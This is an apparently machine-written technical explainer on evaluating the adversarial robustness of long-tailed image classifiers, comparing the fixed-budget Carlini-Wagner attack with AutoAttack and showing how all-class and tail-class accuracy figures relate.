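# Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack as robustness tests for long-tailed classifiers, and why all-class and tail-class accuracy can disagree

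## Long-tailed classifiers and how their robustness is measured

In a long-tailed training set, a few classes have many examples and most have few. Real image collections are often long-tailed because some things are photographed far more often than others. An image classifier trained on such a set tends to do well on the classes with the most examples, called head classes, and poorly on those with the fewest, called tail classes.

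Classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier get the image wrong. Research on defences mostly used balanced data until Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied these perturbations on long-tailed data in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*. They trained a WideResNet, a common image network, in the ordinary way on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 77.16% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.00% once an attacker could perturb them. Adversarial training, the standard defence, raised accuracy on perturbed images to 29.30% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 62.33%.

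Later researchers usually test their methods with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which alters an input to push the classifier's highest score for a wrong class above its score for the right one, or with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Some report accuracy under attack averaged over all classes, some over the tail classes, and some report both. The choice of average can change which method looks best.

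### Building the benchmarks

The usual benchmarks are CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and TinyImageNet-LT. Researchers make each one by discarding training images from a balanced dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 start with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images apiece, with equal numbers in each of their ten or hundred classes, as *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) describes. Number the C classes from i = 0 to i = C−1 and keep this many training images in class i:

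n_i = n_max · K^(−i/(C−1))

Here n_max is the size of the largest class and K is the imbalance ratio, the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. Class 0 keeps all its images, the last class keeps n_max/K, and each class in between is smaller than the one before it by the same factor. For CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50 that factor is about 1.54. Rounding down gives these sizes:

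| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000 | 3,237 | 2,096 | 1,357 | 878 | 568 | 368 | 238 | 154 | 100 |

The class sizes add up to 13,996, which fits the figure of roughly 14,000 in *Improving Tail-Class Representation with Centroid Contrastive Learning* (2021). The two largest classes hold 59% of the images.

CIFAR-100-LT normally has a milder ratio of 10. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) uses a version with 19,572 images, whose classes range from 500 images down to 49. TinyImageNet-LT also has a ratio of 10, but the name covers two different datasets. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 classes, while *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first 20.

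The test set normally stays balanced. CIFAR-10-LT keeps all 1,000 test images for every class, including the class with 100 training images, so the classifier is trained on one class distribution and tested on another. Yuan writes the ordinary training loss as a sum of class losses, each weighted by the class's share of the training images. In the table above, that share is 35.7% for class 0 and 0.7% for class 9, although each makes up 10% of the test set. At harsher ratios, the rare classes barely appear during training. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, a class with five images is missing from about 94% of 128-image batches.

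Zhao et al. and Zhang et al. both define the tail as the 80% of classes with the fewest training images. On CIFAR-10-LT, this puts classes 2 to 9 in the tail, including one with 2,096 images, which most people would not consider rare. Other papers use different cutoffs. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), for example, includes only the last 29 classes of CIFAR-100-LT in the tail.

It also mixes rarity with difficulty. When Wu and colleagues trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, classes 2, 3 and 4 (birds, cats and deer) were clearly less robust than the others. All three fall in the tail under the 80% rule, so some of the gap between head and tail on CIFAR-10-LT would exist without imbalance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) likewise found class 3 the least robust of the ten, even though it has more training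 images than any of the six classes after it.

### Perturbation budgets, PGD and adversarial training

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make to any colour value of a pixel. It is usually 8/255, or eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ε is the budget.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for a harmful perturbation by taking repeated small steps. At each step it computes how the classifier's loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the budget:

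x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the true class, η is the step size, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the perturbation budget. The loss L is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The update keeps only the sign of the gradient, as in *TAET* (2025), so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The usual test setting is 20 steps of 2/255. Four steps in one direction use up the whole budget, and the other sixteen let the search change direction.

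Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, PGD (ten steps in the experiments of Yue et al. and Zhao et al.) approximates the inner maximum by perturbing the images to raise the loss under the current weights θ. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The training loss is still an average over the long-tailed training set, so the head classes dominate it, as they do in ordinary training.

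Wu and colleagues measured the effect of long-tailed training data on each class. Robust accuracy fell from head to tail, as expected, but the head classes were more robust than they were after training on the full balanced dataset. They attributed this to the classifier's bias towards predicting head classes. If a model already favours "airplane", an attacker has more difficulty making it misclassify an airplane. To separate the effect of imbalance from that of having less data, they also trained on a small balanced set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. Accuracy was lower in every class than with the full dataset.

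### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a given attack. People want to know the classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share it would get right whatever perturbation an attacker chose within the budget. Nobody can measure this by exhaustive search, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and the attacker may change all of them at once.

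So an attack tries some of the options. If it succeeds, that settles the matter for that image, because anyone can check that the perturbation is within budget and that the classifier gets the result wrong. If it fails, the image may be safe, or the search may have been poor. The error can only go one way. An image that is safe against every perturbation also survives any particular attack, which gives

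true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack.

Zhang and colleagues define robust risk with the same structure, as the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. A real attack supplies one perturbation per image, and the loss it causes cannot exceed that maximum.

Each attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so when two attacks on the same model give different figures, the lower one is closer to the true value. Yue and colleagues tested GAIRAT, a variant of adversarial training that gives some images more weight than others, on CIFAR-10-LT with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the WideResNet. It scored 27.46% under PGD, 21.65% under Carlini-Wagner and 20.41% under AutoAttack. Once the AutoAttack figure is known, the other two add no information about GAIRAT's true robust accuracy. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack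 shows that PGD failed on at least 7% of the test images even though a successful attack existed.

Comparing two models is harder because an attack can overestimate their robustness by different amounts. In the same experiments, plain adversarial training scored 27.30% under PGD, about the same as GAIRAT, but 25.76% under AutoAttack, more than five points above GAIRAT. Both AutoAttack figures could in principle still be too high, and unequally so, but a stronger attack leaves less room for this.

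The rule also applies only if both attacks were run on the same weights, which can be hard to confirm from published tables. For plain adversarial training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-LT, Zhao and colleagues report 26.86% accuracy under PGD and, in a separate comparison, 28.90% under AutoAttack. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are refined versions of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack is unlikely to be two points higher on the same weights. The two comparisons probably use different training runs, or weights from different points in one run. If so, the PGD figure does not bound the accuracy of the model tested with AutoAttack.

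### The training methods

Eleven methods appear repeatedly in the published comparisons. Several change the logits, the raw scores a classifier gives the classes before converting those scores into probabilities.

- PGD-AT is plain adversarial training with PGD, as above. Some papers just write AT.
- TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ.
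- AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights as well as its input images during training.
- Balanced Softmax, or BSL, shifts each logit during training according to the size of the class; AT-BSL combines it with PGD-AT.
- RoBal uses a cosine classifier, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, and adds corrections for class size and a TRADES-style penalty.
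- REAT gives less weight to attacked images that the model often mistakes for head classes.
- TAET first trains on clean images, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that evens out the classes.
- UDR replaces the search around each single image with a search over nearby distributions of images.
- DAFA gives each class its own loss weight and training budget, based on how close the class lies to others.
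- RobustLT gives rare classes a larger perturbation budget during training, and common classes a smaller one.
- CGRm, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tracks which wrong classes absorb the errors of each class and pushes those particular pairs apart.

The last four are add-ons. Zhao and colleagues run each of them on top of PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP, so a label such as "PGD-AT + DAFA" means one base method plus one add-on.

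Balanced Softmax deserves a closer look, since so many of the others build on it or compete with it. With z_i for the logit of class i and n_i for its number of training images, the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log( n_y^τ · e^(z_y) / Σ_i n_i^τ · e^(z_i) )

where τ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Take an image of class 9, with 100 training images, against class 0, with 5,000. The loss multiplies the head class's term by 50 relative to the tail class's. To reach even odds the network must give class 9 a logit higher by log 50, or about 3.9. At test time the correction goes away and the higher logit stays, so the rare class has a better chance than it would have had after ordinary training.

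Balanced Softmax accounts for most of RoBal's improvement over plain adversarial training. Yue and colleagues added RoBal's components to adversarial training one at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT. Plain adversarial training reached 54.91% accuracy on clean images and 26.75% under AutoAttack. Adding Balanced Softmax alone raised these to 70.21% and 29.48%. The complete RoBal reached 70.34% and 29.54%, but took nearly twice as long to train per epoch. Yue and colleagues then added data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), which improved the results further. Zhang and colleagues call this augmented version simply AT-BSL, so the results they list under that name include the benefit of augmentation.

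RobustLT changes the training attack rather than the logits. Its training budget for a class grows with the square root of log(n_max/n_i), scaled so that the average over training images stays at the usual 8/255. With Zhang and colleagues' setting for CIFAR-10-LT, the formula gives class 0 a budget of 5.6/255 and class 9 about 12.9/255. The budgets rise gradually to these values, over the first 80% of training for most base methods. The test attack still uses a budget of 8/255 for every class.

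CGRm starts from RobustLT's budgets. Every ten epochs (passes over the training set), it attacks a subset of the training images and records which wrong classes the model predicts. For each class, it picks up to three wrong classes to push away, favouring those that receive many of the errors, have many training images and are close to that class in the network's internal representation. It also gives classes with low robust accuracy more weight in the loss.

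### Recovering head-class accuracy

All-class accuracy is robust accuracy averaged over every test class, and tail-class accuracy is the same average over the tail classes only. Many papers print these two and leave out the head classes, but a reader can work out the missing number. The all-class figure is a weighted average:

all = w_head · head + w_tail · tail

The weights are shares of *test* images. With a balanced test set and the 80% rule they are 0.2 and 0.8, even though the head classes of CIFAR-10-LT hold 59% of the training images. Rearranging gives

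head = (all − w_tail · tail) / w_head

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10-LT under AutoAttack, Zhao and colleagues report 28.90% accuracy over all classes and 15.48% over the tail. The tail is eight of the ten classes, so head-class accuracy is (28.90 − 0.8 × 15.48) / 0.2 = 82.58%. The all-class figure is therefore far from the accuracy of either group. About 1,650 of the 2,000 head-class test images are classified correctly under attack, compared with about 1,240 of the 8,000 tail-class images.

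Dividing by 0.2 also magnifies rounding error. Each printed figure can be off by up to 0.005 points, so the recovered figure can be off by up to 0.045. This is harmless here, but the second decimal place of a recovered figure is not reliable enough to compare two methods that are close.

The same calculation works for the other benchmarks in that comparison, again for PGD-AT under AutoAttack:

| Benchmark | Imbalance ratio | All-class accuracy (%) | Tail-class accuracy (%) | Head-class accuracy, recovered (%) |
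|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 50 | 28.90 | 15.48 | 82.58 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 17.42 | 15.53 | 24.98 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 10 | 12.74 | 10.18 | 22.98 |

The two CIFAR rows happen to have almost the same tail-class accuracy, although one task has ten classes and the other a hundred. The 11-point gap between their all-class accuracies therefore comes entirely from the head classes, which make up a fifth of the test images. The gap between head-class and tail-class accuracy is 67 points on CIFAR-10-LT and under 13 on the other two. The milder imbalance ratio probably explains part of that difference, and the two easy head classes of CIFAR-10 probably explain another part.

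## The case for the Carlini-Wagner attack

Papers on long-tailed robustness often have a column headed "CW", after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attack used is usually a variant that keeps their loss function but drops most of the rest of their published method, which affects both what the number means and how far to trust it.

### The original attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier assign an image x to a wrong class t of the attacker's choosing. (The conference version came out in 2017, so later papers cite it under that year.) An optimiser can't work directly with the condition "the classifier predicts t", because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and has no useful gradient. So they turned the condition into a penalty:

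minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, Z_i is the logit of class i, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The function f is a margin loss that measures how far the largest other logit is above the target's. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before f stops falling. If κ = 0, f stays at zero once the target's logit is the largest, and the optimiser has only the distance left to reduce, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out as an advantage. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20.

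Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest successful perturbation, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large later in the search. Logits change roughly linearly between the two images, so a single c works throughout when f uses logits.

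Two practical problems remained. A perturbed image must still be an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels can leave one stuck at its limit with a zero gradient, so Carlini and Wagner introduced a new variable w and set

x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is valid whatever value w takes, and the optimiser can move w freely.

The other problem was choosing c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes. If it is too large, the search reaches the target class quickly but with a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked below c = 0.1 and always worked above 1, but with larger perturbations. The best value is usually the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner searched for it with 20 rounds of binary search, each running 10,000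 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser. That makes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target, although Adam usually got close to its final answer within the first 1,000 steps of a round.

Carlini and Wagner also built a version for the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel and the distance that perturbation budgets limit. Penalising only the largest change failed because the gradient then acts on one pixel at a time and the search oscillates between pixels. They instead penalised the amount by which each pixel's change exceeded a threshold. Each time all the changes fitted under the threshold, they lowered it by 10%, and they stopped when the changes no longer fitted.

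### Defensive distillation

The Carlini-Wagner attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network of the same size. In earlier tests, distillation had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack and fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images. Their new attacks then succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tested. The older attacks had failed because distillation inflated the logits until the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero.

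Raising the distillation temperature had seemed to make networks harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the perturbation their attack needed. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by taking images built with κ = 40 to fool an ordinary network and showing that they fooled the distilled network as well.

This result was a good reason to adopt the attack as a test. A defence had looked nearly perfect because existing attacks couldn't get a gradient from it. But the result was obtained with the full 200,000-step attack, against a defence that few people now use.

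### What "CW" usually means now

As early as 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues optimised Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD and labelled the result "CW" in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explicitly describes the same method, in which the margin loss replaces cross-entropy inside PGD. *CausalAdv* (2021) includes a "CW-20", with 20 iterations, alongside its "PGD-20". The clearest name is "PGDCW", used in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), but it isn't widely used.

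Zhang and colleagues, who proposed RobustLT, cite the original attack and give their settings as 20 steps of size 2/255. The original has no fixed step of this kind, so they almost certainly ran the PGD version, the fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner attack. Its loss for an image of true class y is

L(x′, y) = max over i ≠ y of z_i(x′) − z_y(x′)

This is the margin with its sign reversed. There is no target class, no distance term and no c. With Zhang and colleagues' settings the attack goes as follows:

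1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the logits and find the wrong class j with the highest one.
3. Compute how z_j − z_y would change with each colour value.
4. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises z_j − z_y.
5. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original or outside the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 20 updates are done, then check whether the classifier still gets the image right.

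Suppose a toy image has two pixels and a classifier has three classes, where A is the true class. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each logit changes at a constant rate per level of pixel value (out of 255). In a real network, these rates change at every step.

| Class | Logit at the start | Change per level, pixel 1 | Change per level, pixel 2 | Logit after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
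| A (true) | 2.00 | +0.02 | −0.03 | 1.90 |
| B | 1.50 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.07 | 0.30 |

B is the strongest rival, so the loss is B's logit minus A's, 1.50 − 2.00 = −0.50, and C's logit does not affect the update. The gradient of the loss is B's row minus A's row, which is −0.04 for pixel 1 and +0.01 for pixel 2. The update therefore lowers pixel 1 by two levels and raises pixel 2 by two. A's logit falls to 1.90, B's stays at 1.50, and the loss rises to −0.40. The classifier still predicts A.

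### A distance or a pass rate

The two attacks produce different kinds of result:

| | Original attack (L2 version) | Fixed-budget version |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Smallest perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class | Any wrong class within 8/255 |
| Gradient steps per image | Up to 200,000 for each target class | 20 |
| Result for one image | A distance | Right or wrong |
| Result for a test set | Average distance, or a distribution of distances | Robust accuracy |

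The average perturbation an attack needs can show an improvement that accuracy at a fixed budget does not. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average perturbation from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about 3 to about 6 pixel levels out of 255. Both averages are below today's usual budget of 8 levels, so a test at that budget would mostly record failures with or without distillation.

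Distances can also give robust accuracy, if the attack minimises the same kind of distance that the budget limits. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is the share of images that need a larger perturbation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) used the L∞ version this way, at smaller budgets for CIFAR-10, but the attack needed so much computation that the test covered only 100 images, ten per class. On CIFAR-10-LT, ten images per class would give 80 images from the eight tail classes, so each would change tail-class accuracy by 1.25 points.

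Results from the L2 version don't convert to a per-pixel limit, because the attack may put a large change into a few pixels and exceed that limit. Something like this probably explains an odd figure in the paper that introduced TRADES, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). One TRADES model kept 81.55% accuracy under an L2 version of DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, at a budget of 0.031 per pixel. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.08% at the same budget. A "CW" figure from the original L2 code could be too high for the same reason, so it shouldn't go in a table next to figures from the PGD version.

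### Why the fixed-budget version is worth running

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong (zero is a tie), so any update that raises it moves the image closer to an error or further into one. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, a classifier can get one image right with a cross-entropy of 2.2, if the other nine classes split the remaining probability evenly, and get another wrong with a cross-entropy of 0.7. A search that raises cross-entropy may therefore make the classifier less confident without bringing it closer to a mistake.

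The attack also takes little compute. Its 20 steps require 20 forward and backward passes per image, whereas an image that survives AutoAttack goes through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries. Running more steps may not lower accuracy much further. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) ran PGD with cross-entropy on a classifier trained by Madry and colleagues' method, and its accuracy was 51.2% at 7 steps, 47.6% at 20 and 47.2% at 100.

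The best argument for the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack is that it changes only the loss. Most adversarial training uses PGD on cross-entropy, so a test with the same attack can reward a model for resisting that attack in particular. Zhang and colleagues run PGD and CW with the same settings. If both attacks run on the same weights, any real difference in their scores comes from the loss.

Croce and Hein's appendix shows how much the choice of loss can matter. They ran PGD with several losses on 43 published classifiers, using 100 steps and five restarts. For the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, one of their step sizes was 2/255, the same as Zhang and colleagues'. At that setting, the margin loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy on 16 of the 25. Cross-entropy gave lower accuracy on the other nine, but never by more than about 1.1 points. The margin loss sometimes lowered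 accuracy by a much larger amount. A classifier by Pang and colleagues had 56.04% accuracy under cross-entropy and 44.41% under the margin loss, less than a point above its AutoAttack figure of 43.48%. Another classifier by the same group fell from 85.73% under cross-entropy to 0.54% under the margin loss.

With momentum added to PGD, the average robust accuracy of all 43 classifiers was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. Three cases like these account for about three quarters of that gap. The margin loss changes little for a typical classifier, but it is worth running to catch the occasional one whose robustness is mostly an artefact of cross-entropy.

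The CW attack can also shrink the measured lead of a sound method. In *CausalAdv*'s tests on balanced CIFAR-10, TRADES was 3.0 points ahead of plain adversarial training under PGD (56.69% against 53.65%) but only 1.3 points ahead under CW (54.87% against 53.58%). In tests by Yue and colleagues on long-tailed data, PGD overestimated GAIRAT's robustness by 7 points relative to AutoAttack, and the margin loss accounted for 5.8 of those points.

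The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack is also a useful check on long-tailed methods that enlarge the training budget for rare classes. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) found that as the training budget grew, accuracy under PGD rose while accuracy under the fixed-budget CW attack fell. The paper's explanation is that the network sees more and more PGD examples and learns to resist those in particular. It describes poor results under CW for training budgets above about 19/255. RobustLT and CGRm keep their enlarged budgets for rare classes well below that level, but a gain in tail-class accuracy under PGD alone would still be weak evidence for either method.

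### Where it falls short

Carlini and Wagner's original procedure used several random starting points, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and a separate search for each wrong class when they wanted to find the easiest one to reach. The fixed-budget version usually has one loss, one run and one step size, and it targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

A classifier can appear robust under both cross-entropy and a margin loss and still do badly against a stronger attack. Wang and Zhang trained their classifiers with perturbed labels as well as perturbed images, and tested them carefully by the standards of 2018, with up to 1,000 PGD steps on both losses. Croce and Hein later tested two of these classifiers. At a step size of 2/255, the second kept 69.10% accuracy under cross-entropy and 65.86% under the margin loss, but AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93%. Agreement between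 PGD and CW is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the two differ only in their loss.

No fixed step size suits every classifier. Under the margin loss, a classifier by Mustafa and colleagues kept 14.75% accuracy with steps of 2/255 but 4.42% with steps of 16/255. The larger step weakened the attack on a classifier by Shafahi and colleagues, which kept 49.27% accuracy instead of 45.93%. Averaged over all 43 classifiers, accuracy under the margin loss was about one point lower with an adaptive step size than with PGD with momentum at a fixed step, so using a fixed step is usually a small problem, though it is occasionally a large one.

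A single run of an attack can miss errors that a second run would find. Madry and colleagues found that 20 restarts of PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 90.4%.

The toy classifier shows that following the strongest rival can miss a successful attack. After four updates both pixels have reached the limit of the budget, at −8 and +8. A's logit is 1.60 and B's is 1.50. The remaining sixteen updates change nothing, so the image counts as robust. But if both pixels had gone up by 8 levels, C's logit would have been 2.42 and A's 1.92, and the classifier would have been wrong. The attack never tried that direction because C started in third place. Cross-entropy would have found it because its gradient weights each rival by probability, and C's logit is so sensitive to the pixels that C outweighs B even with a probability of only 12%.

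In this example, a random start would put C ahead of B about 18% of the time, and the attack would then succeed. Restarts probably help less on real images, because random changes to 3,072 colour values largely cancel out and seldom change which wrong class scores highest. The alternative is to target several wrong classes in turn. Carlini and Wagner described an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target.

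Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted attacks using a rescaled form of the margin loss, with five restarts for the untargeted attack and nine target classes for the targeted one. The targeted attack gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Madry and colleagues' classifier had 46.03% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 44.28% under the targeted one, a difference of 1.75 points. The difference was 12.48 points for a classifier by Kim and Wang.

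None of those datasets is long-tailed, and on long-tailed data the loss may differ between head and tail classes. If a classifier is biased towards head classes, the strongest rival for a tail-class image will often be a head class, and that may well be the easiest mistake to cause. The best target for a head-class image is less obvious. If this is right, following the strongest rival would overestimate head-class accuracy more than tail-class accuracy.

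## The case for AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that users don't have to choose a loss, a step size or a number of runs for each classifier. They blamed many overestimates of robustness on PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and papers that tested only with PGD or weaker versions of it. AutoAttack therefore combines two improved forms of PGD with two attacks that work differently. Its settings are the same for every classifier, so two groups testing the same weights should get nearly the same result.

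### Four attacks in a fixed order

The standard version runs these attacks one after another:

1. **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 iterations and accepts any wrong class.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss** (difference of logits ratio) makes nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) also makes nine runs of 100 iterations. It looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat, moves towards it, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within the budget.
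4. **Square Attack** makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the image, which shrink as the search goes on, and keeps a change only if the classifier's output gets worse.

AutoAttack includes FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation, as the original Carlini-Wagner attack does but the usual "CW" test does not.

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Each attack then runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after every earlier attack. For example, the second of Wang and Zhang's classifiers gets 9,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right before any attack. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy leaves 6,962 of them correct, targeted Auto-PGD then leaves at most 2,973, and 2,693 stay correct after all four attacks. The order of the attacks affects the running time but, apart from randomness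 in the attacks, not the final accuracy.

This filtering leaves only the hardest images for the later attacks, so they can look weak in the log of an AutoAttack run. On its own, targeted FAB reduces this classifier's accuracy to 29.10%, lower than any other component does.

These are Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 classifiers, with each attack run alone on the whole test set. The last column shows AutoAttack. All figures are robust accuracy in percent, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

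| Classifier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang (second) | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

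Cross-entropy, FAB and Square each fail badly on at least one of these classifiers. FAB doesn't fool Xiao and colleagues' classifier on any image, while Square does better on it than either form of Auto-PGD. Targeted DLR is the most dependable component. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any classifier in the study, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

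AutoAttack's accuracy figure for Wang and Zhang's classifier is also about two points below the figure from its best component, because different attacks succeed on different images. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the classifier is robust on none of the images. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended scoring a defence by the best attack on each image.

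### Auto-PGD's momentum and step size

Auto-PGD adds momentum to the PGD update:

z(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η(t) · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + 0.75 · (z(t+1) − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) ]

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

The step size η starts at twice the budget, or 16/255, which is enough to take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. With 100 iterations, Auto-PGD then reviews the step size at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these holds:

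- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

There are 19 updates between the first two checkpoints, so at least 15 must raise the loss for the step to pass the first condition. After halving the step, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. If every checkpoint led to a halving, Auto-PGD would use steps of 16/255 for 22 iterations, 8/255 for the next 19 and 4/255 for the next 16, reaching the usual 2/255 only after 57 iterations. The large early steps explore the whole budget, and the smaller later steps refine the best result.

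Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mostly on classifiers where a fixed step of twice the budget worked best. PGD with steps that large is close to a random search, so Croce and Hein take its success as a sign that the classifier's gradients were misleading.

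### The DLR loss

Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on for the logits from largest to smallest. The DLR loss for an image of true class y is

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the margin. Dividing by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits cancels the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier has four classes and the true class comes first:

| Logits | Margin | DLR |
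|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 5 − 3 = 2 | −2 / (5 − 1) = −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 50 − 30 = 20 | −20 / (50 − 10) = −0.5 |

Multiplying every logit by ten changes none of the classifier's decisions, so its true robustness stays the same. The margin grows tenfold while DLR stays at −0.5. Cross-entropy is more sensitive to scale, which is how defensive distillation falsely appeared robust.

For a chosen target class t, the loss becomes

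Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 however the logits changed, as long as their order stayed the same. The attack would then have no gradient to follow. With the new denominator, the loss is −4 / 4.5, or about −0.89, and it rises as the target's logit approaches the true class's. This version is also unaffected by rescaling the logits.

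DLR is better than the margin loss mainly because it is less likely to do badly on a particular classifier. With Auto-PGD, the average accuracy of the 43 classifiers was 48.53% under DLR and 49.46% under the margin loss. On individual classifiers, however, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

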